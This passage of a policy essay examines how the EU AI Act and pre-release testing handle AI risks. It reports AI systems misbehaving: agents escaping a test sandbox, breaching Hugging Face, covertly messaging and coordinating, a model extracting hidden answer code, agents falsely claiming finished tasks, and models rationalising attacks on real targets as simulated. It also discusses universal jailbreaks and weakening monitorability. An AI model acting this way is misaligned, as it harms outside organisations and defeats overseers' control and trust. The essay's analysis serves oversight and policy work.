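Most of the letters are harmless, but one may tell a family that the council has refused it housing, and the chatbot may give the wrong appeal deadline or cite a rule that doesn't exist. Boine and Rolnick mention lawyers who filed briefs with court cases that a chatbot had invented. The Act's high-risk rules don't require anyone to assess this risk, because "drafting letters" is not a listed use. The US Energy Department's Copilot, which lost its high-impact label, poses the same problem.

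Ranking applicants is clearly high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example. The council can't claim an exemption, because ranking people by their personal data is profiling. The use is still high-risk if a manager reads the top ten applications before deciding, since the European Commission's draft says human involvement has no effect on whether a use falls under Annex III. The danger is that the council won't have the assessments the law requires, because the developer excluded hiring and considers the matter closed, while the council thinks of itself as a customer and has never heard of Article 25.

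The benefits chatbot is harder to classify. Annex III covers systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to evaluate a person's eligibility for essential benefits. A chatbot that only explains the rules probably falls outside this category. The law firm ADVANT Nctm reports that the Commission treats some supporting tasks, such as supplying references to regulations, as candidates for an exemption. But a resident can type in her income, her rent and her children's ages and ask whether she qualifies. If the chatbot answers no, it has arguably evaluated her eligibility, even though the council meant it only to explain the rules.

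Since August 2026, she must at least be told that she is dealing with AI (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*). If the answer is wrong, she may never apply. The council then has no refusal on file, she has nothing to appeal, and a comparison of refusal rates between groups won't include her. If she asks an independent charity's chatbot instead, this Annex III entry does not apply, because the charity is not acting for a public authority.

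The council could set up its chatbot to explain the rules and decline to judge individual cases. This would give it a purpose narrow enough to assess, and staff could check whether it keeps to that purpose by posing as a few hundred invented residents and asking it questions. But residents would no longer get what they most wanted, an answer about their own case, and some would put the same question to an ordinary chatbot at home, which the council does not have to assess.

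## Can tests before release establish what a model can and will do?

For the most serious dangers, such as help with large cyberattacks, the EU's Code of Practice relies on tests before release. The programming model that took over 8 of 40 simulated company networks can clearly break into some networks, but its developer can't conclude that the other 32 are safe from it.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI for cyberattacks, describes a test result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Testers see only what the model did under the conditions they tried, and a user with a better prompt or more patience may get it to do more.

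### What a score leaves out

Chance alone makes the score uncertain. If the 40 networks are a random sample of similar ones, a score of 8 is consistent with a true success rate of about 10% to 35%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The developer's top tier starts at 10 networks, or 25%, so the test can't show whether the model's true success rate falls in that tier. Even a model that failed on all 40 networks could have a true success rate of up to about 7%.

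Test results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose it breaks into a certain network once in every ten attempts on average. A tester who lets it try once will probably record a failure, but a gang that runs it 50 times will almost certainly get in, because the chance of 50 failures in a row is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, for example by improving the prompts, retraining the model or giving it tools. Stelling and colleagues, who graded companies' safety frameworks, found that one framework listed all three methods but didn't explain why they would match a real attacker's efforts. The developer's safety margin, which treats taking over 7 networks as taking over 10, may still be too small. A model that took over 6 would pass, but would reach 12 if someone then built a tool that doubled its success rate.

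*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends that developers publish each result as a lower bound and disclose the conditions they tried. A hospital's security staff could then see that testers had given the model only one attempt per network, and be less reassured by the score. A developer that still runs the model on its own servers should also keep monitoring how people use it. A developer that plans to let anyone download the model has to do this testing before release, because it will have no control over the model afterwards.

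Cheating can also make a score too high. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. Deciding how to treat them would be even harder in a hacking test, because finding a way around the rules is close to the skill testers want to measure.

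Testing just before release can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a developer's own staff may use a model long before the public does, and that some of the worst loss-of-control risks could arise then. Apollo is an evaluator that wants earlier access to models, so it has an interest in this argument, but testing the finished model can't prevent damage an earlier version has already done.

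### When a model suspects a test

Testers also want to know what a model will do, so they need it to behave as it would in ordinary use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, one pre-release model considered whether it was being tested.

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as usual. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) looked for evidence on this in Anthropic's published account of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal workings during safety tests and linked its awareness of a test to a choice it made in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or nothing on whether this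 awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore know to trust the test results somewhat less, but not in which direction to correct them.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models, working as agents, respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. In their study on OpenAI's research blog, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, all six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. This is the opposite of the obvious worry, that a model behaves well only while it thinks someone is watching.

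Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and a wrong description had the opposite effect from a correct one. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. For example, a model might ignore a warning because it thinks the testers want to see whether it can finish the job, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. A model that correctly guesses that the test is about warnings could look safer than it is.

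An incident at AISI in July 2026 is a good reason not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model seems to have thought that nothing was real. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

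AISI's researchers reran the situation in simulations (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and they advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

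AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less like the conditions in which attackers will use the model.

### A trial in a biology laboratory

Even an accurate score measures only what the model does in a test, but what matters legally is what people could do with the model's help. Researchers have measured both in biology.

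In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of on-screen tasks relevant to biological weapons. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the models' best performance.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested in a real laboratory whether AI models help novices do biology work. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked through five tasks that stand in for the process of building a virus from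 its genetic sequence. They received objectives but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials. The models lacked the filters that would normally block dangerous requests, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

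The trial found no significant difference, but so few people finished that it could have missed a real one. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled the results across all tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The trial is therefore decent evidence that those models did not have a huge effect on beginners, but only weak evidence against a moderate effect.

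This kind of evidence takes a long time to collect. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, about 22,600 hours in total. Eight weeks is twice the 20 business days that the Code of Practice treats as enough for most evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic both released newer models before the participants finished, and the results came out six months after the laboratory work ended.

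Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), went back to the trial participants' conversations with the models and found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, such as the wrong DNA fragments for a task. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. This undercuts the reassuring explanation of the trial's result, that laboratory work depends on manual skills no chatbot can teach. Those skills surely still matter, but repeating the trial with today's models could well show a larger effect. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

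### From a score to a probability

To decide whether to release the programming model, the developer has to use test results to estimate the harm it might cause. The classic method for this kind of estimate comes from nuclear power. A 1975 study by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. Engineers could do this because they knew the reactor's parts and how each might fail.

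*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to examine whether risk modelling works for AI. It fits poorly because people use general-purpose models in open-ended settings, and nobody can list in advance all the ways these models might fail. The Code of Practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what that is.

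They compare two proposals. One traces a scenario step by step and estimates the probability of each step. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events before it. Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. Suppose 50 gangs a year try to shut down a hospital. Each has a 10% chance of finding a flaw in the hospital's software, then a 40% chance of using it to take over the network, then a 50% chance of doing enough damage to close the hospital:

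50 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1 closure a year.

If the new model raises the chance of finding a flaw to 30%, the estimate triples to 3 closures. But gangs that find a flaw only with the model's help may be less skilled at the next step. If the average chance of taking over the network falls to 20%, the estimate is 1.5 closures. A Bayesian network explicitly includes this link between the steps, which a scenario estimate that treated them as independent would leave out. However, a Bayesian network also needs more estimates, and Jackson and colleagues note that experts find it hard to give reliable ones.

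Suppose another 50 gangs hear about the model and try too. The estimate doubles, back to 3. The developer can test how well the model finds flaws, but no test of the model will show how many criminals will use it. Records of past attacks help a little with the estimates for hospitals. Almost no such records exist for an attack with a new biological weapon, so nearly every number in the chain would be a judgement.

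A model of this kind is still useful for finding which guess matters most. In the example, the number of gangs matters as much as anything the developer measured, which is a reason to ask the police as well as the testers. The developer can also correct the numbers after real attacks. Until then, the estimate could be 1.5 or 3, depending on the assumptions the developer chooses.

### How much risk to accept

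Suppose the developer's safeguards lower the estimate to 1.2 closures a year, compared with 1 without the model. The residual risk is one extra closure every five years. Someone could reasonably accept that risk if hospitals also used the model to find and repair flaws in their own software, although that benefit needs an estimate too.

This kind of calculation is less useful for rarer and more severe harms. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people has the same expected toll as 100 certain deaths a year. A country can check an estimate of 100 deaths a year by counting them, but it can't check the 1 in 10,000 against experience. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected toll is ten times as high.

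Another tradition declares some risks intolerable instead of calculating whether the benefits outweigh them. Jackson and colleagues trace it to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. A regulator could forbid the release of any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, without needing to know how many novices will try to build one. But the regulator would still have to define "substantial" and test whether a model crosses that line, and the test would have all the difficulties of the laboratory trial.

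Developers have sometimes used a more cautious rule. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Missing knowledge led these companies to add protection, whereas in Canada's questionnaire it lowers the score. The drawback is that legitimate biologists will run into more refusals. Bengio and colleagues also warn that governments which act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. But a developer can remove an unnecessary filter within days, so this rule seems easier to reverse than most laws.

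### Whether the safeguards work

If nobody can rule out a dangerous ability, the decision to release depends on the safeguards. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025) collects 831 measures from 13 prominent documents by governments, standards bodies and researchers, and sorts nearly all of them into four groups: governance, technical security, day-to-day operations and transparency. Governance, which includes board oversight and whistleblower protection, accounts for 30%.

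Their database gives each measure an identifier, a name and, where available, a description, but doesn't rate how much the measure reduces any risk. A developer can use the list to check its mitigation plan for omissions, but not to choose between two measures. The names can also mislead, because different documents use "red teaming" (roughly, adversarial testing) for different activities by different people. A regulator who reads that a company did red teaming therefore learns little about what the company did.

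Some safeguards do have measured results. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways around a model's safety rules. They found them in every system they tested, but the time needed rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Several hours of work will put off a curious teenager, but a gang that expects a large ransom can spend that long. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes unless the developer blocks it.

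A developer can't estimate the remaining risk by multiplying the original risk by the share of bad requests its filter misses. Suppose two filters each miss 5% of bad requests. If they fail independently, only 0.25% get past both. But if the same trick fools both, an attacker who knows the trick gets through every time. A useful test therefore has to imitate determined attackers, as the Code requires, and the developer has to repeat it as attackers learn.

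Developers also use monitors, which are often AI models, to watch what an agent does and read the reasoning it writes down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening in the newest models, some faster than AISI expected. A developer that tested its monitor on last year's model would have to test it again before relying on it for this year's.

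### What imperfect tests can detect

A flawed test can still show change if the flaw stays about the same. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 leading systems over two years, in fields that include cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. If testers understate every model's ability by about a third, a rise from 2 networks to 8 is still about a fourfold improvement on the test. The longer time needed to find jailbreaks and the better laboratory advice are changes of this kind. Both would be good reasons to revise an estimate of the probability of an attack, though neither gives that probability.

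A high score is stronger evidence of what a model can do than a low score is of what it can't. If the model really took over 8 networks without cheating, more skill or time on the testers' part could only have raised the score. A low score may mean only that the testers lacked skill or time. The developer can reasonably tighten its safeguards because of a rising score alone, but before relaxing them after a low one, it should also know how hard the testers tried.

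Comparisons over time become less reliable if the flaws in tests grow as models improve. Anthropic's figures suggest that awareness of being tested influences its newest model more often than it influenced earlier ones, and METR found a record rate of cheating. Bengio and colleagues conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder, and that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed as a result. If the next programming model also takes control of 8 networks in the test, its developer will have to check whether the model has stopped improving or has started to respond differently to the test.

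## What happens when a system acts on its own, or changes after it was assessed?

The bank's loan model produces a score, which doesn't affect the applicant until someone acts on it. If the bank uses an agent instead, it may send a refusal before any employee has looked at the case. The bank can assess the score by testing the model on old loans, but to assess the agent it would also have to foresee which records the agent will consult and what it will do when one is missing.

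In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, the law professor Chris Reed and five student researchers distinguish choosing a goal from choosing how to reach it. The bank still sets the goal, but the agent chooses the means, can change them as it learns more, and can recruit other agents to help.

Reed and colleagues think agents are harder to predict than people. That may make it harder for a regulator to treat an agent like an employee, even though employers already answer for staff whose methods they can't fully predict. An agent may confuse correlation with cause, or accept risks the bank would not. If the bank asks an agent why it refused someone, the agent will give a plausible explanation that may have nothing to do with how it reached the decision.

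*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) finds that ISO/IEC 42005, the international guidance on impact assessment, works well for identifying the people a single agent affects but has no method for an agent that delegates work to other agents. For example, the bank's agent might ask a second agent to verify an applicant's job, and the second agent might email her employer. The bank's assessment may not mention employers.

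### Four regimes that assume foresight and control

Reed and colleagues examined the rules for online platforms, data protection, UK financial services and the EU's AI Act. All four rely on the regulated organisation to run the usual risk management cycle. This approach assumes that the organisation can foresee and control the risks, including risks from technology it buys. It also assumes that people make the decisions and can explain them afterwards.

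The platform rules are the hardest to apply to agents because they depend on who provided the content. The EU's Digital Services Act covers information that one user supplies and another requests. The UK's Online Safety Act covers content that a user generates on a service or uploads to it. If a company tells an agent to promote its business, and the agent prompts the platform's own AI to write the posts, it's unclear whether any user generated them. The law already limits what Ofcom, the UK regulator, can investigate. It could investigate whether the platform X had assessed the risk of users seeing illegal AI-generated images, but not how the standalone Grok service created them.

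Data protection law works better here because liability depends on results. A scoring system at the Dutch tax authority marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected this. By the same reasoning, the bank would be responsible for whatever its agent did with applicants' data.

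UK financial rules also set outcomes and make senior managers personally responsible for them. But Reed and colleagues observe that regulators soften such duties once they issue guidance, because a firm that followed the guidance often only has to fix the fault. The UK regulators they studied had produced only research papers and consultations on autonomous AI. The AI Act, by contrast, prescribes processes in detail, so an official can confirm that a developer ran a test without asking whether the test made anyone safer.

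Careful monitoring can also count against a firm, as testing for discrimination can in Colorado. If the bank finds a bias in its agent's records, several regulators could use that evidence against it.

Reed and colleagues would keep the deployer primarily responsible but extend regulation to its suppliers. UK financial firms must already make certain suppliers disclose important developments, cooperate with the regulator and give access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial customers. The UK Treasury can also designate a supplier as critical if its failure could threaten the financial system, and the supplier must then carry out annual self-assessments and incident exercises. Reed and colleagues suggest that, at least until better measures exist, the agent itself should perform no worse than a human would in the same situation. Reviewers would get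 live access to its logs and possibly the authority to suspend it.

The human standard is easy to apply to one decision, because a court can ask other loan officers what they would have done. It works less well when many firms use the same model, a risk the paper raises. Suppose the loan officers at two banks each wrongly refuse 6% of good applicants, and make their mistakes independently. Only 0.36% of good applicants are then refused by both banks. If both banks switch to agents that also wrongly refuse 6%, but always the same people, each agent does as well as a human, but 6% of good applicants can't borrow from either bank, almost 17 times as many as before.

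### Keeping people in charge of an agent

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer has to understand the system's limits, monitor it and be able to stop it. The degree of oversight should fit the risk and the system's autonomy. Nannini and colleagues infer that reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is sometimes too late. The bank can correct a note in an applicant's file the next day, but it can't unsend a refusal or easily recover a payment. A person has to be able to intervene before the agent takes an irreversible action if the risk would otherwise be unacceptable.

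Asking for approval too often undermines human oversight. Suppose the agent takes 40 steps per application and the bank receives 50 applications a day. At 15 seconds per step, a loan officer would need more than eight hours to approve all 2,000 steps, and would probably stop reading them. If the officer approved only the final decisions, an eight-hour day would allow almost ten minutes for each. Nannini and colleagues suggest that the agent continue with any work that doesn't depend on the action awaiting approval, so that managers have less reason to cut oversight to save time.

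They also warn that an instruction such as "don't delete files" is not a security control, because the agent may not obey it. An agent that summarises email is safer if it cannot send or delete anything. Training can make the problem worse if it has rewarded a model, even accidentally, for evading oversight. In one study they cite, agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the computer system showed otherwise, so an overseer should check the bank's records as well as the agent's account.

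The legal scholar Melanie Fink, cited by Nannini and colleagues, fears that the overseer could become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that nobody in that position could have prevented. This seems likely in a bank where a junior officer approves refusals but has no power to change the agent's permissions. Whoever set those permissions should bear at least part of the responsibility.

The AI Act does not define "agent", and according to Nannini and colleagues, the AI Office had published no specific guidance on agents by early 2026. Progress since then appears slow. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, was still discussing agents as a possible topic for its work.

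### Which changes require a new assessment?

After a "substantial modification", the developer of a high-risk system has to repeat the conformity assessment. A change after sale counts if the developer did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and if it also either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. For the bank's agent, the definition would probably lead to results like these:

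| Change | Probably no new assessment | Probably a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The developer tested the tool in the original assessment and added it later as planned | The agent gains access to applicants' social media, which nobody assessed, and its error rates change |
| Memory | The agent remembers documents until it finishes an application | The agent carries memories from one applicant to the next, and the gap between districts grows |
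| Instructions | The bank changes the tone of its letters | The bank tells the agent to make hiring decisions too |
| Model version | The developer planned the update and tested it against the original limits | An unplanned replacement makes the agent less accurate or harder to stop |

If the bank makes the change itself, it can take over the developer's duties under Article 25. The Commission's compute test for modified general-purpose models does not help in judging such changes, because adding tools, memory or instructions requires no training.

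The definition gives developers a reason to describe future changes broadly in their first assessment. A software company could write that its agent "may use additional data sources" and later argue that it had planned for social media. Nannini and colleagues would not accept this, because in their reading, behaviour stays within the original assessment only if the developer foresaw, tested and documented it and assessed its risks. An agent that chooses among documented tools would meet that standard. One that keeps updating its parameters from customers' data might need a new assessment, unless the developer had planned and tested for that learning.

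The hardest case is drift, a gradual change in behaviour that nobody ordered. An agent might find an unexpected use for a tool, or build up memories that slowly alter how it treats applicants. EU product law, from which the Act takes its idea of modification, was written for separate updates. The Commission's guide to product rules treats updated software as a new product if three conditions hold:

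- the update changes the product's functions or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not anticipate
- the hazard has changed or the risk has increased
- someone supplies the modified product or puts it into service

Drift may involve no update and no new supply. The bank is still running the agent it bought, and no day stands out as the one when it became a different product.

To make drift measurable, Nannini and colleagues want developers to save regular copies of an agent's tools, memory and rules, compare its behaviour with the original assessment, and investigate when a measure crosses a preset limit. The bank's analyst already does part of this by comparing error rates each month. But if the gap between districts grows from two points to four and nobody saved the agent's memory from the month before, the analyst can't tell whether the agent or the mix of applicants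 changed.

Nannini and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that developers could not lawfully sell a high-risk agent in the EU if nobody could trace its drift. They described this as the current legal position, but the EU has since postponed the high-risk duties. The exemption for older systems further weakens their conclusion, because an agent that drifts without a redesign might stay exempt for years.

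The conclusion would also be hard to enforce, because Nannini and colleagues concede that nobody has yet published adequate methods for evaluating drift in groups of agents. This seems acceptable for loans, since the developer can clear the agent's memory after each application and lose only some of the benefit of experience. Data protection law already has a better trigger, since Article 35 of the GDPR requires a review when the risk changes, whether or not anyone modified the software.

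### The incidents of summer 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know which model had carried out the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with deliberately reduced safeguards, and they had escaped the test environment.

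The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, and reported no effect on its customers' data.

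OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission and leaving messages for other agents. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant this was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's monitoring produced an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and staff connected the two events the next day.

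The agents were also working on separate tasks and did not have permission to communicate, but they found ways to share discoveries and divide up work. Some adopted goals that other agents had suggested. An assessor who tested one agent at a time might have learned a lot about its skill and still underestimated what the group could do.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its models had entered the systems of three real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that provided the test environment. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred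 rows of a company's data.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued. Mythos 5 suspected they were, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The newest, a research model, stopped. Anthropic warns that these cases are not a controlled comparison, and describes them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That may be right about the cause, but the distinction makes little difference to the company whose database the model opened.

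Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it could reach had noticed nothing and might never have found out without the review. The case supports disclosure, since one company's admission led to the discovery of incidents at another. Axios reports that Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

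The incidents weaken the case for one of the remedies for agents, which is to remove an agent's access to a tool. This is safer than telling the agent not to use the tool, but the restriction is software, and OpenAI's agents were good at getting around software. Ordinary restrictions are probably enough for a loan agent. But a developer testing a model's hacking ability has to assume that the model might get around them, and monitor it during the test.

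### The Commission's inquiries

Officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the European Commission about the incidents before telling the public (Foo, 2026). Anthropic had identified all three of its incidents by 24 July, so if the Code of Practice's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches applied, its deadline for reporting them was about 29 July. The officials did not say which day Anthropic told the Commission.

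The incidents happened before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, though the duties already applied, as Tech Policy Press noted at the time. It is unclear whether the Commission could fine a company for a failure in April or July, but it can ask how the company now runs its tests.

Its first formal requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia in late August, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. They covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether developers run models in environments the models can't escape, according to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

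OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily. Euronews reported in October that the AI Office had judged these insufficient and sent both companies requests about the incidents. By late November the Commission wanted more details. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

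On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December the Commission had not announced an investigation.

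### Does the Act cover tests and internal use?

The companies may not have broken the AI Act even if their precautions were inadequate. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they go on the market or into service. It also excludes systems and models developed and used only for scientific research. Lawyers disagree about whether these exemptions cover the summer's incidents.

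The Act's text fairly plainly supports the companies. They were testing models, and OpenAI says it never intended to release the research model that drove most of the Hugging Face attack. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and neither company meant to leave the simulation. There is also a practical argument for the exemption, because developers have to test dangerous abilities before release and might test less if they risked a fine whenever a test went wrong.

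The argument for applying the Act starts from Article 55, which requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. If everything before release were exempt, the word "development" would add little. The Act also requires developers to notify the Commission of a powerful model while they are still training it, and a recital says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A model's escape during a test is also close to the loss of control that legislators had in mind.

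The companies could answer that "development" refers to training choices that cause harm after release, such as using corrupted data, and that a recital can't override an article. That answer is reasonable for a model that no customer will ever use, but much weaker for one already on the market, because the exemption covers only what happens before release. OpenAI acknowledges that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part, and Anthropic had already released or has since released two of its three models. For each of these models, the Commission would need to compare the test date with the EU release date.

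OpenAI's own account of its plans for the main model could also decide which duties apply, as with the intended purpose of a chatbot. In July the company called the model "pre-release", according to Axios, and in August it called it an internal-only research model. If a developer plans to sell a model, its eventual model report should deal with a serious incident during testing, but a developer that never sells the model may never have to write a report.

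*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that academics who publish their models or code on platforms such as Hugging Face may come under the Act, despite the law's stated aim of leaving research alone. Under a narrow reading, a doctoral student who shares a small model could have legal duties that a company doesn't have for a far more capable agent it uses only internally.

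Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources suggested treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which could avoid some of this dispute. The Commission could argue that a company selling models with systemic risk must also control the risks of the infrastructure on which it develops and tests them. This seems to be the Commission's best argument about the commercial models. It would be difficult to extend to a research model with no link to any product, and the EU's Court of Justice would probably have to decide.

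Where the harm occurs also matters, because Article 55 concerns systemic risks in the EU. Stanciuc reports that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based there. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers assert that AI systems have already attacked European computer systems in loss-of-control incidents. They call for full enforcement.

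Internal use is different from testing. If a developer's staff use an unreleased agent every day to write the company's commercial software, it is hard to call this research. A recital would exempt a company's own model from the duties for general-purpose models if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that writes the code behind a chatbot arguably fails the first condition. But these duties depend mainly on placing a model on the EU market, so a developer that uses its agent only in California could argue that they never applied. California's SB 53 avoids this problem because its reporting duties for large developers extend to internal use.

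## Can a government strategy cover what single assessments miss?

Every assessment described so far covers one model, one system or one use. Some effects appear only when many organisations use AI at the same time, and each organisation can truthfully report that its own contribution is small.

### Small effects that add up

*Smart cities and cumulative effects on fundamental rights* (Christofi, 2023) describes a city that installs cameras at busy junctions to count passers-by and spot unusual events. Because the city deletes the data quickly, the loss of privacy seems proportionate to the benefit. Later the city puts sensors in parks to see how people exercise, counts passengers at bus stops, and adds noise meters to street lights, which dim when a group gets loud at night. Each project may also seem proportionate on its own, yet together they could leave residents with few places where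 nobody monitors them. Amsterdam had 321 smart city initiatives and no central strategy for them, according to research that Christofi cites.

Combining data also makes people easier to identify. Suppose one project's sensors at bus stops and another's in parks record the same anonymous phone in a city of 100,000 people. The phone's bus journeys fit 200 residents and its running routes fit 500. If the two patterns are unrelated, only about one resident fits both (100,000 × 0.002 × 0.005 = 1). The combined data could therefore identify the phone's owner, even though each project's assessors could correctly write that their own data identifies nobody.

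*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) points out that some harms are too small to detect in single conversations. If a chatbot misled 1 user in 1,000 about an election, a test of 500 conversations would probably miss the problem, but a chatbot with 100 million users would mislead 100,000 of them.

Dependence on a few models is harder to see from inside one organisation. Two banks that rent the same model may wrongly refuse the same applicants, and may lose access to it on the same day. In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted foreigners' access to an Anthropic system, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). A European hospital might plan to switch suppliers in such a case, but the plan could fail if thousands of other customers switched at once.

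A single assessment can also miss job losses that add up across many systems. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022) asks assessors to consider a customer service chatbot together with similar systems in its sector. If one council's chatbot replaces four enquiry clerks, the council can probably find them other work. If 300 councils do the same in one year, 1,200 clerks will be looking for similar jobs. Bengio and colleagues classify labour market effects as a systemic risk of general-purpose AI, but employment isn't among the four risks that every signatory to the EU's Code of Practice must assess.

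Agents with different owners can also affect one another. A letting company's agent might lower a tenant's rating after the bank refuses her a loan, and the bank's agent might then count the lower rating against her next application. Both agents would be following instructions that their owners had assessed. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha's warning that in such cases several parties' components can cause harm together without anyone knowing which one is responsible.

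Individual complaints are unlikely to stop these effects. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, gives three reasons. People often don't know that a system has harmed them. The harm to each person may be too small to justify the cost of a challenge. People may also agree to share their data in return for some benefit, although part of the harm falls on others. Courts are also reluctant to forecast a system's effects. Christofi notes that in a case about police facial recognition, the English Court of Appeal declined to consider hypothetical future uses.

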